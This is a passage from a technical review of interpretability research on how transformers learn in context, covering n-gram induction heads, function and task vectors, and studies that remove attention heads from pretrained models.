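The transformer's predictions were closer to those of n-gram methods than to the truth, at least over the first 100 symbols. A two-layer transformer was closer to a bigram model (0.20) than to a trigram model (0.25), so deeper models seem to match longer contexts. The three kinds of evidence agree, but none of them shows that removing the head in layer 5 would damage the predictions.

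Akyürek and colleagues also built n-gram heads into two of the weaker architectures, RetNet and GLA. These heads have fixed attention, divided evenly among the tokens that followed exact matches, and training only determines what they do with the result. The distances below are from the true probabilities:

| Built-in heads match | RetNet | GLA |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in heads | 0.392 | 0.624 |
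| One token | 0.310 | 0.302 |
| One and two tokens | 0.229 | 0.211 |
| One, two and three tokens | 0.217 | 0.207 |

An ordinary transformer scored 0.203. One-token matching accounted for most of GLA's improvement, but both architectures needed two-token matching to get close to the transformer's score.

### Giving partial matches some weight

Most possible two-token contexts never appear in a given text, so matches quickly run out as contexts get longer. If a context has appeared once, strict counting gives the token that followed it a probability of 1 and every other token 0, so the loss is infinite if a different token comes next. Classical n-gram models avoid this by smoothing, which moves some of the probability to other tokens, often by using shorter contexts as well.

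D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that an induction circuit can smooth its own estimates if its attention isn't perfectly sharp. In their construction, *k* heads in the first layer each copy one of the last *k* tokens, so every position holds a record of its context. One head in the second layer then compares the current context, at position *t*, with the context before each earlier token $x_s$, and gives that token a weight:

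$$w_s = \exp\Big(\sum_{r=1}^{k}\beta_r\,\mathbf{1}[x_{t-r+1}=x_{s-r}]\Big), \qquad p(m)=\frac{\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} w_s}{\sum_{s} w_s}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the two contexts agree at a position and 0 otherwise. Each matching position multiplies the weight by $e^{\beta_r}$, so an earlier context's weight grows exponentially with the number of positions that match. The matching positions don't have to be adjacent.

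Suppose that the head compares two positions, both with weight β. One earlier context matched at both positions, and "a" followed it. Three others matched at one position, and "b" followed each of them. If there are no other contexts and no start-of-sequence token, then

$$p(\text{a}) = \frac{e^{2\beta}}{e^{2\beta}+3e^{\beta}} = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+3}$$

| Weight per matched position (β) | Probability of "a" | Probability of "b" |
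|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

At a weight of 0, matching has no effect and the head outputs how often each token occurred. The two tokens are equally likely at a weight of about 1.1, where one full match counts as much as three partial ones. As the weight grows, the probability of "a" approaches 1, so strict matching is the limit of large weights.

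This resembles Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes unigram, bigram and longer estimates in fixed proportions, except that the circuit's proportions depend on the text. If the full context has never come up, the partial matches get all the weight, without a separate rule for that case.

### The start-of-sequence token as a pseudo-count

A head with nothing to match can fall back on the special token at the start of the text, as Elhage and colleagues' induction heads did. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, attending to this token raises every token equally. It acts as a pseudo-count, a small number of imaginary observations that the model adds to the real ones. If the start token has weight $e^{\kappa}$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the estimate becomes

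$$p(m)=\frac{e^{\kappa}/|V|+\sum_{s:\,x_s=m} w_s}{e^{\kappa}+\sum_s w_s}$$

With strict matching and a suitable κ, this reduces to adding a constant α to every count:

$$p(m)=\frac{N(u,m)+\alpha}{N(u)+\alpha|V|}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens and α is 1. After a single full match followed by "a", the probability of "a" is 2/6, or 0.33, and each of the other four tokens gets 0.17. After 20 such matches, "a" gets 21/25, or 0.84. The start token's influence is large at first and shrinks as matches accumulate.

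To see whether models learn this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences built from five symbols, in which the next symbol depended on the last two. In one set of sequences, each two-symbol context had its own next-symbol probabilities, unrelated to those of other contexts. Models without a start token spread their attention over partial matches, which substituted for pseudo-counts, while models with a start token attended only to that token and exact matches.

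In another set, contexts that ended in the same symbol had similar probabilities, so partial matches were informative. The models used partial matches even when they had a start token, and gave more weight to a match on the most recent symbol than to a match on the one before it. A version of the circuit with two trainable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, predicted as well as fully trained transformers, which is strong evidence that the formula describes what these small models do.

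The evidence about the start token is weaker because the researchers fixed its vector to favour no symbol, so the models only had to learn how much to attend to it. A language model would also have to learn the neutral vector, or achieve the same effect some other way.

### Choosing the right context in pretrained models

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) looked for context-sensitive matching in models trained on ordinary text. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated these "chunks" in a random sequence. Every token appears in every chunk, usually with a different successor, so matching only the current token gives several candidates for the next one, and the right one depends on the chunk. In a harder version with shorter chunks, the chunks themselves formed larger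 repeating groups.

Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the prompt alone. The researchers identified induction heads with the usual test on repeated random tokens and found two kinds. Those in earlier layers attended to successors from any chunk, while some in later layers came to prefer successors from the right chunk as the sequence went on. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance and badly impaired the largest model's. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect.

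The adaptive heads need information about which chunk they are in. Saanum and colleagues trained probes on each head's output to detect whether the current chunk was the same as the previous one. They called the heads whose probes did this well "context-matching heads". One of them, in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, attended to the previous token, and another attended to several preceding tokens.

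When the researchers removed the first of these heads, an induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right chunk. A previous-token head looks back only one position, but a chain of them can carry a longer context forward.

Removing all the context-matching heads also sharply reduced the accuracy of the models' predictions. This result is harder to interpret because the group includes previous-token heads, which basic induction depends on too. The experiment on one head separates the two functions better, because the induction head lost only one of them.

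*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open pretrained LLMs with several known prediction methods on hidden Markov models, in which each symbol depends on a hidden state that changes over time. No single method matched the LLMs in all 75 settings.

They then patched the activations of one model, Qwen-3-1.7B. When the last symbol was almost enough to identify the hidden state, patching the model's bigram information changed its predictions. When the symbols were noisy and the state changed slowly, the same patch had essentially no effect, although a probe could still easily decode the bigram information. Patching a representation based on the last four symbols changed the predictions in both cases. The model therefore seems to use a longer context when one symbol isn't enough to infer the state.

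This supports n-gram heads only in part, because Dai and colleagues' four-symbol method adds up a separate contribution from each symbol, whereas an n-gram head finds earlier contexts that match the current one. Their results also suggest caution about Akyürek and colleagues' probes, since a model can contain information that its predictions don't depend on.

### How much carries over to natural text

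The synthetic studies use between 2 and 18 symbols, so a sequence of a few hundred symbols contains most short contexts many times. In natural text, matches for contexts of two or three words are rare, so a model has to rely much more on partial matches and on what it learned in training. Unlike random symbols, words also resemble one another, but the soft-matching estimator treats two tokens as either the same or different, so it ignores the similarity between "ship" and "boat".

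Training on natural text differs too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that successive batches of ordinary text are unlikely to come from completely different distributions, whereas they do when every sequence has its own Markov chain. A language model can store common word pairs in its weights and may gain less from counting them in the prompt.

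Induction heads form in models trained on natural text if the text repeats itself enough. Aoyama and colleagues trained small two-layer models on English web text and varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated token pair. Prefix-matching scores rose with this share, and no induction heads formed when it was 30%. None formed when the models could see 16 tokens or fewer at a time, either. The experiments measured one-token matching, so they don't show whether the heads also used longer contexts.

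*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* provides direct evidence for longer matching on natural text in a two-layer model. At one stage of the analysis, letting the queries and keys draw on the last three tokens raised the share of the loss recovered from 62% to 76%. Each key could then use the candidate token for copying and the two tokens before it, which is enough for a two-token match.

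Akyürek and colleagues also tried their built-in heads on natural text, in models with 340 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens. Adding heads that match one, two and three tokens to a transformer lowered its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 16.96 to 15.82, a drop of 6.7%, or about 0.07 nats of loss. In GLA, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, and adding the longer matches lowered it to 15.24.

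So longer matches help predict real text, and they help more than one-token matches alone. Since adding fixed heads improved predictions, the ordinary transformer hadn't fully learned to use these longer matches. Larger models trained on more text might learn to use them without fixed heads, which would shrink the gain.

Saanum and colleagues' test on natural sentences shows a different limit. One prompt mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then says that after seeing the Alamo the writer realized "how much I liked San". An adaptive induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early induction head attended to both about equally. They found the same pattern over 32 prompts. The word before "San" is different each time, so matching the last two tokens can't determine which city fits. The head has to use the earlier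 mention of the Alamo, which is closer to matching by meaning than to counting n-grams.

### Does this replace prefix matching?

N-gram heads mostly extend the prefix-matching account. They keep the two-step circuit, and one-token induction is the special case where the context has length one. Olsson and colleagues had already allowed for loose matching on several tokens, and the later work on n-gram heads makes that idea precise enough to test.

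The standard test for induction heads can't distinguish the two accounts. In a repeated string of random tokens, each token nearly always has the same predecessor, so a head that matches one token and a head that matches two will attend to the same places. Some heads that researchers identified as induction heads since 2022 may therefore be n-gram heads, as Saanum and colleagues' adaptive heads suggest.

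The description of the head's output changes more. In the copying account, a head finds a token and promotes it, which is a mistake if a different token comes next. In the n-gram account, the head estimates how likely each continuation is, so giving "boat" a probability of 0.75 can be exactly right even when the next word is "ferry". This fits the loss-based meaning of in-context learning well, because the loss rewards accurate probabilities over many tokens.

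Soft matching helps much less with few-shot learning when the answer isn't in the prompt. At the end of "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a head that compares the last two tokens finds two partial matches, both on the colon. The soft-matching estimator gives "Athens" and "Beijing" equal shares, and "Cairo" gets only the same share of the pseudo-count as every other token that hasn't appeared.

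## Function vectors: carrying a task instead of a token

An attention head that copies can only raise the tokens it attends to. If it gives position *j* a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention, and full attention to a token would raise that token's score by *c*, then its effect on any token *m* is

$$\Delta(m) = c\sum_{j:\;x_j = m} A_{ij}$$

"Cairo" does not appear in "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", so copying has zero effect on "Cairo" whatever the attention pattern. Looser or longer matching doesn't help, because it changes only the attention shares $A_{ij}$.

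The model learned in pretraining that Cairo is the capital of Egypt, but "Egypt:" on its own could just as well be followed by a currency or a language. Only the examples indicate that the task is to name the capital, so something has to carry that information from the examples to the last token. Todd and colleagues searched the attention heads for this mechanism.

### Extracting a function vector

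A function vector is a sum of outputs from certain heads that makes a model perform a task when added to its activations. Todd and colleagues ranked the heads by the activation patching described earlier. For each task, they averaged a head's output over 100 ten-example prompts that the model answered correctly, and measured its effect on 25 prompts with shuffled answers. They then built and used the vector like this:

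1. Keep the heads with the largest average gains across all tasks.
2. For one task, add up the average outputs of those heads.
3. Add the sum to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

The average gain is a head's FV score. If $\bar a_h^t$ is the average output of head *h* on task *t*, $\tilde p$ is a shuffled prompt and *y* is its correct answer, then

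$$\text{FV}(h) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{|\tilde P_t|}\sum_{\tilde p\in\tilde P_t}\Big(P(y\mid\tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h^t) - P(y\mid\tilde p)\Big), \qquad v_t = \sum_{h\in H}\bar a_h^t$$

where $H$ is the set of top heads and $v_t$ is the function vector. The score averages over tasks, so the same heads supply the vector for capitals and the vector for antonyms, and only their outputs differ. In GPT-J, $H$ has 10 of the 448 heads. Even the best of them raises the probability of the right answer by only about five percentage points, so the vector's effect comes from several heads together.

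The main results cover six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | No examples | No examples, plus vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, plus vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

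These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten proper examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. On 34 further tasks without examples, the vectors brought GPT-J to 46% and Llama 2 to 74%. The vectors worked better with shuffled examples than with none, which suggests that even wrong answers supply something the vectors lack, such as the format.

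The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continues "When you think of Egypt," with pyramids and mummies. With the capitals vector, it continues "you think of Cairo, the pyramids, and the Nile". When this sentence was tested with different countries, the vector raised the share of continuations that named the capital from 7% to 72%.

### A trigger or a list of likely answers

When Todd and colleagues converted the capitals vector into token probabilities, the top five tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. The vector might just make all capitals more likely, with the word "Egypt" determining which one the model picks. To test this, they built substitute vectors that decode to almost the same probabilities. On capitals, a substitute that matched the top 100 tokens scored 58%, though this varied widely between runs, and one that matched the whole vocabulary scored 29%,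 compared with 83% for the original. For antonyms, the figures were 5%, 40% and 48%. Raising the probability of likely answers therefore seems to account for only part of the effect.

Antonyms also rule out a simple form of word arithmetic. If adding a fixed vector *v* to the vector for "big" gave "small", and adding it to "small" gave "big", then

$$w_{\text{big}} + v = w_{\text{small}}, \quad w_{\text{small}} + v = w_{\text{big}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

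and the two words would have the same vector. Yet a single function vector does make models give antonyms in both directions, so later layers must do something more complicated with it. The choice of layer points the same way. Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers and have almost no effect in the last ones, where a vector that simply raised the right tokens should still work.

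*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) found a similar gap in six newer models. Nadaf applied each model's final conversion to probabilities at every intermediate layer to see where the correct answer became readable. Vectors could make a model perform a task even when the answer wasn't readable at any of those layers. They worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Nadaf computed the vectors as differences between average activations rather than sums of head outputs, but the result supports the idea that the vector triggers a computation that later layers carry out.

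Some function vectors can be added and subtracted. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "copy the last country in the list", added the one for "give the capital of the first country" and subtracted the one for "copy the first country". The combined vector made GPT-J name the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten examples instead of the vector. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, so it is far from general.

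### Task vectors

At about the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found something similar by a different method. They proposed that a model first compresses the examples *S* into a vector θ and then applies θ to the query *x*:

$$T(S, x) = f\big(x;\,\theta(S)\big)$$

To test this, they had to stop θ from depending on the query, and the answer from depending directly on the examples. For capitals, their method would go like this:

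1. Run the model on "Greece → Athens, China → Beijing, Peru →", where "Peru" is a dummy query.
2. Save the whole residual stream at the last arrow, after a chosen middle layer.
3. Run the model on "Egypt →" alone, and replace the residual stream at the arrow with the saved one.

Over 18 tasks and seven models, replacing the examples with the vector kept about 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy. Without either, the models reached 10–20%. A second test kept the examples in the prompt but added a vector from a different task. When the examples showed the task of giving the next letter and the vector came from prompts for capitalizing letters, the model performed the vector's task 77% of the time.

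A task vector contains everything the model has written at one position up to a certain layer, so it can show at what depth information about the task is available, but not which heads brought it there. A function vector comes from a few chosen heads, and is added to the stream instead of replacing it. In GPT-J, adding an average of the whole stream raised accuracy without examples to 9.5%, compared with 57.5% for the function vector. This suggests that choosing the heads removes a lot of interference, although it isn't a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, which replaces the stream at the layer that works best.

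### Where FV heads attend

At the last colon of the capitals prompt, FV heads attend mostly to the example outputs, "Athens" and "Beijing". An induction head would attend to the same two words, because each follows an earlier colon. A few-shot prompt therefore can't show whether a head with this attention pattern is an induction head.

Todd and colleagues used repeated random tokens to tell function vector (FV) heads apart from induction heads. Three of GPT-J's top ten FV heads had fairly high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56), but several of the others didn't show the induction pattern at all. Some other heads had high prefix-matching scores but low FV scores. The team concluded that induction heads contribute to function vectors, along with heads of other kinds. They didn't report copying scores, so even the three overlapping heads may not fully meet the 2022 definition of an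 induction head.

An FV head can attend to "Athens" without copying it. By the middle layers, the position of "Athens" may also hold information about how Athens relates to Greece, and a head could carry that forward instead of the name. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads described earlier resemble function vectors in this respect, because they carry a word's role in a pattern. Researchers have removed induction heads and FV heads separately to see which kind few-shot accuracy depends on, and have tracked whether heads change from one kind into the other during training.

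### Changing the word or changing the language

Feucht and colleagues' translation experiment, mentioned earlier, gives the clearest evidence that models handle the content of an answer separately from the task. Concept heads changed the word in the answer, and the heads that changed its language instead were the top FV heads. Feucht and colleagues put five example translations in each prompt, and inserted the saved outputs at the last token for each of the ten tokens that Llama-2-7b generated. If the first prompt translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and the second translates "rain" from Japanese to Chinese, the typical results are:

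| Heads whose outputs they inserted | Typical answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| None | "rain" in Chinese |
| Concept heads | "child" in Chinese |
| FV heads | "rain" in Italian |

They also tested the FV heads on 128 pairs of prompts, inserting the heads' outputs from French-to-English prompts into German-to-Russian ones. The model tended to answer in English but still translated the word from the German prompt. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one.

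Inserting the outputs of either set of heads changed only the word or only the language, whereas a set that carried a finished answer would have produced "child" in Italian. The word and the output language must therefore reach the last token at least partly through different heads, and later layers combine them. The capitals prompt may work similarly, with one set of heads bringing "Egypt" and another bringing the request for a capital, before later layers retrieve "Cairo". Feucht and colleagues tested only translation, though.

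Concept copying heads and FV heads aren't completely separate. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest FV score, and the two scores correlated weakly but positively in all four models. Translation is also a special case because the output language is part of the task. The FV heads may carry "translate into Italian" or just "write in Italian", and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

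### Whether the vector stays the same in other formats

A function vector that represented a task in the abstract would be much the same however a prompt presented the task. Todd and colleagues took vectors from prompts in a question-and-answer layout and added them to prompts in 20 other layouts, such as one using "input:" and "output:". With the vector added, average accuracy was 40% on prompts without examples and 76% on prompts with shuffled examples, which is lower than in the original layout but far higher than without the vector.

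Bigger changes of format have much stronger effects. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and plurals, from English word pairs, pairs in another language and multiple-choice questions. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90, even across different relations. Vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

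The researchers then added antonym vectors to a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Without a vector, the model leaned towards the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The three antonym vectors had very different effects:

- The vector from English pairs raised "sweet" by 56 percentage points.
- The vector from French pairs mostly raised the beginnings of French antonyms.
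- The multiple-choice vector raised an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in its source prompts began with one.

These vectors therefore combine the relation with the form of the expected answer. This makes it more likely that the language switch in Feucht and colleagues' experiment partly reflects an instruction about form.

Opiełka and colleagues found heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. Vectors from these heads raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But the vectors had little effect on prompts that didn't already contain the task, and almost none of the heads were FV heads. Models seem to represent "antonym" fairly abstractly but not to rely much on that representation when they answer few-shot prompts. The FV heads were more stable across formats than their outputs were. When the researchers patched activations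 from one format into another, they found the same FV heads.

This stability may depend on having examples in the prompt. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared vectors from examples with vectors from short instructions, such as "Map a country to its capital city". The instruction vectors also raised accuracy, from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the two kinds of prompt shared only seven of their top 20 heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones.

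Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which is what we'd expect if they carry different information. However, adding the same vector twice sometimes helped about as much, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues note that they can't rule out a common representation that their method missed. Still, different prompts for "give the capital" don't seem to all produce the same function vector.

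### From examples to a vector

Function vectors show that information about the task is present at the last token and affects the answer, but not how the model worked out the task. The head outputs in a function vector come from prompts that the model had already solved, so much of the inference may be over by the time the researchers record those outputs. Hendel and colleagues say they don't explain how the model forms or uses its task vector.

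Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose an answer to the first question. They conjecture that a task vector works like a single example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. If the columns of *X* and *Y* are the example inputs and outputs, and β holds the blending weights, the blended example has input *X*β and output *Y*β. In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the model then predicts outputs by multiplying new inputs by

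$$W = (Y\beta)(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. It therefore can't handle most tasks that run in both directions, such as mapping "a" to "A" and "A" to "a". If *y* = *Wx* and *x* = *Wy*, both vectors lie on that line, so *y* = *cx* for some number *c*. Applying *W* again gives *x* = *c*²*x*, so *c* is 1 or −1, and *y* can only be *x* or −*x*.

Llama-7B mostly behaved as the theory predicts:

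| Task | Ten examples | Task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Swapping case, in both directions | 100% | 55% |
| Singular and plural, in both directions | 76% | 51% |
| Antonyms | 83% | 73% |

When the task was to swap case, the vector usually produced the right letter but chose the right case only slightly more often than chance. Antonyms would be an exception to the rule if a word and its opposite have roughly opposite vectors. For some other pairs, such as present and past tenses, prompts with ten examples also worked much less well when the task ran in both directions than in one, so the vector isn't the only problem there.

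The theory doesn't fully apply to function vectors. It implies that a rank-one matrix couldn't map each day of the week to the next, since all seven days would have to share one vector. But a function vector for "next item" made GPT-J follow Sunday with Monday and Monday with Tuesday. Large models probably already have a way to find the next day, and the vector only has to trigger it.

### Tasks that one vector can't carry

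In GPT-J, function vectors had little effect even on some simple tasks, such as finding synonyms, naming an athlete's sport or judging the sentiment of a sentence. The sentiment vector decodes to "positive" and "negative", which are the correct labels, so encoding the right answers isn't enough to make a function vector work.

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, tested harder tasks on newer models. They compared eight ordinary examples with a function vector and no examples:

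| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, examples | Llama 3.1 8B, vector | Qwen3-8B, examples | Qwen3-8B, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 71% | 64% | 69% | 37% |
| Upper case | 100% | 51% | 100% | 98% |
| Reversing the input | 48% | 6% | 67% | 21% |
| Removing duplicates | 38% | 2% | 77% | 57% |
| School maths problems | 80% | 42% | 91% | 64% |

On the maths problems, models given the vector scored only four or five points higher than they did with neither the vector nor examples. The researchers used function vectors as a baseline for their own method, and the results vary a lot between models, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

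Their method starts from an exact description of how examples change a head's output:

$$u = w\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what the head takes from the examples. A function vector adds a fixed amount at the last token. Xiong and colleagues estimated $w$ and $b$ for every head and applied them throughout the query and at each generated token.

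In Qwen3-4B, this approach reached 39% accuracy on reversing the input, but only 8% when the researchers restricted it to the fixed wording around the query. For removing duplicates, accuracy fell from 17% to 2% when they left out the generated tokens. In these tasks, the examples seem to affect how the model reads the input and how it produces each part of the answer, which one vector at the end of the prompt can't reproduce. Reversing a list is also an extractive task, so besides identifying the task, the model has to find the right token to copy at each step.

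## Removing heads from trained models

Adding a function vector can make a model perform a task, but this doesn't show that the model normally depends on the heads that supply the vector. Testing that requires removing heads. If induction heads do most in-context learning, removing them should hurt performance much more than removing the same number of other heads. It should also mainly reduce what the model gains from context, so few-shot accuracy should drop towards accuracy without examples, and the token-loss difference should shrink.

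Olsson and colleagues ran ablations only on small models and measured only the token-loss difference. Later studies removed heads from much larger models and mostly measured few-shot accuracy. Some concluded that induction heads are essential, while the most detailed comparison found that they hardly matter when function vector (FV) heads are left in place.

### Pruning a model with 66 billion parameters

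Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, an open model with 4,608 attention heads. They used 14 tasks, mostly question answering and commonsense reasoning, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Testing every head by removing it would have taken too long, so they estimated each head's importance from gradients:

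$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\,\left|\,a_h^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

Here $a_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the output shrank to zero.

The researchers then removed heads 10% at a time, starting with the least important. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The model could lose fewer of its feed-forward blocks without much harm, about 20% when the prompt had no examples and only about 10% when it had some.

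To connect this to induction, Bansal and colleagues scored every head for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. As they removed heads, starting with the least important, the model's total prefix-matching score fell slowly until 40% of the heads were gone, then sharply. The heads that mattered for the tasks therefore tended to be good at prefix matching, especially when the prompt contained examples. Copying scores fell steadily from the start, so even unimportant heads could copy.

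This is only a correlation, because the researchers never removed the induction heads specifically. Their results also point partly the other way. Between 40% and 70% removal, the model quickly lost prefix-matching ability while its accuracy held up, so these tasks probably didn't need much of that ability.

### Removing the induction heads themselves

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran the more direct test on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked heads by prefix matching alone, because Bansal and colleagues had found copying so widespread. They then replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% of heads, about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024, with their averages over ordinary English text. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

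Some of the tasks used strings of letters. In the repetition task, the model had to label strings like "XHXH" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar". Other tasks used pairs of words, such as a fruit and an animal ("Foo") or a piece of furniture and a profession ("Bar"). In the version with two labels, no example shared a word with the new pair, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching exact words.

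| Task and number of examples | Full model | Top 1% induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: repetition, 10 | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama: word pairs, two labels, 10 | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama: word pairs, four labels, 20 | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
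| InternLM2: repetition, 10 | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2: word pairs, two labels, 10 | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2: word pairs, four labels, 20 | 77.3% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four. The drops are much larger than those from random removal, though they vary a lot between tasks. (In the text, Crosbie and Shutova give 18.3 points as the largest drop on the ten-example word pairs in Llama. Their table shows that this figure comes from blocking attention, described below, and that removing heads lowered accuracy by up to 32.2 points.)

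They also tested ordinary language tasks, measuring the benefit of examples as ten-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. In Llama, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On a sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. These percentages can exaggerate the effect when the original benefit is small. For example, a 113% fall would turn a benefit of 10 points into a loss of only 1.3 points. But on nearly every task, the removal reduced ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy, as we would expect if induction heads mainly help the model learn from examples.

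Another experiment kept the heads but blocked part of their attention. On the letter tasks, no label, colon or line break could attend to the tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind. In Llama, blocking this pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the repetition task to 65.3%, almost as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2, blocking it in the top 3% lowered accuracy more than removing them did (to 61.2%, against 72.5%), perhaps because a head that has to attend elsewhere passes on misleading information.

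Crosbie and Shutova took this as evidence that the heads work by prefix matching and copying. But the blocked pattern includes attention from the last colon to the labels in the examples, where FV heads also attend. The experiment shows that these heads need to attend to the labels, which they could use either to copy a label or to extract the task.

Two other studies also found large effects. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) rebuilt the letter and word tasks for Llama-3.1-8B and scored items with and without the pattern separately. Removing one induction head did little. Removing three or more lowered the share of letter patterns that the model recognized by about 76 percentage points. On random letter strings, the model at first did better, which suggests that part of the change was a shift towards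 answering "Bar". The model also started to produce broken output, so not all of the drop reflects a failure to learn the pattern.

Pouw and colleagues got their large effect in a speech model by removing 50 heads, while removing 50 random heads had little effect. Neither study checked whether the removed heads were also FV heads.

### Comparing induction heads with FV heads

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) made this comparison in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and one Llama 2 model.

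They scored every head for both induction and FV, and took the top 2% on each measure, or about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest models. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models, and shared only 5–15% of their heads in the other five. FV heads also tended to be in slightly deeper layers. But the two scores were related. In most models, a typical FV head scored higher for induction than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high for FV.

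Yin and Steinhardt measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to find the FV heads, with 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt. They removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages over the tasks. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models, but removing induction heads still reduced it more than removing random ones. The two effects converged as the researchers removed more heads.

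This convergence could simply mean that the two groups of heads increasingly overlapped. To avoid this overlap, the researchers used what they call ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for FV, and vice versa.

Suppose that a model has 100 heads, so that the top 2% is two heads. Its best heads for induction, in order, are A, B, C and D, and its best for FV are C, E, A and F. The top pairs have no head in common, but groups of three do:

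| Removing three heads | Without exclusion | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked by induction | A, B, C | A, B, D |
| Ranked by FV | C, E, A | C, E, F |

Without exclusion, any damage from losing C is attributed to both groups, although C might matter only because of its role in function vectors. Exclusion leaves C in place when the researchers remove induction heads, and leaves A in place when they remove FV heads. In the seven models where the top sets didn't overlap, exclusion makes no difference until more than 2% of the heads are removed.

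With exclusion, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing FV heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that earlier studies may have credited induction heads with the effects of heads that also carried function vectors.

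The replacement values could have affected this result, because averages over few-shot prompts retain information the prompts share. But setting the outputs to zero, or replacing them with another head's output, led to the same conclusion.

### The two measures give opposite rankings

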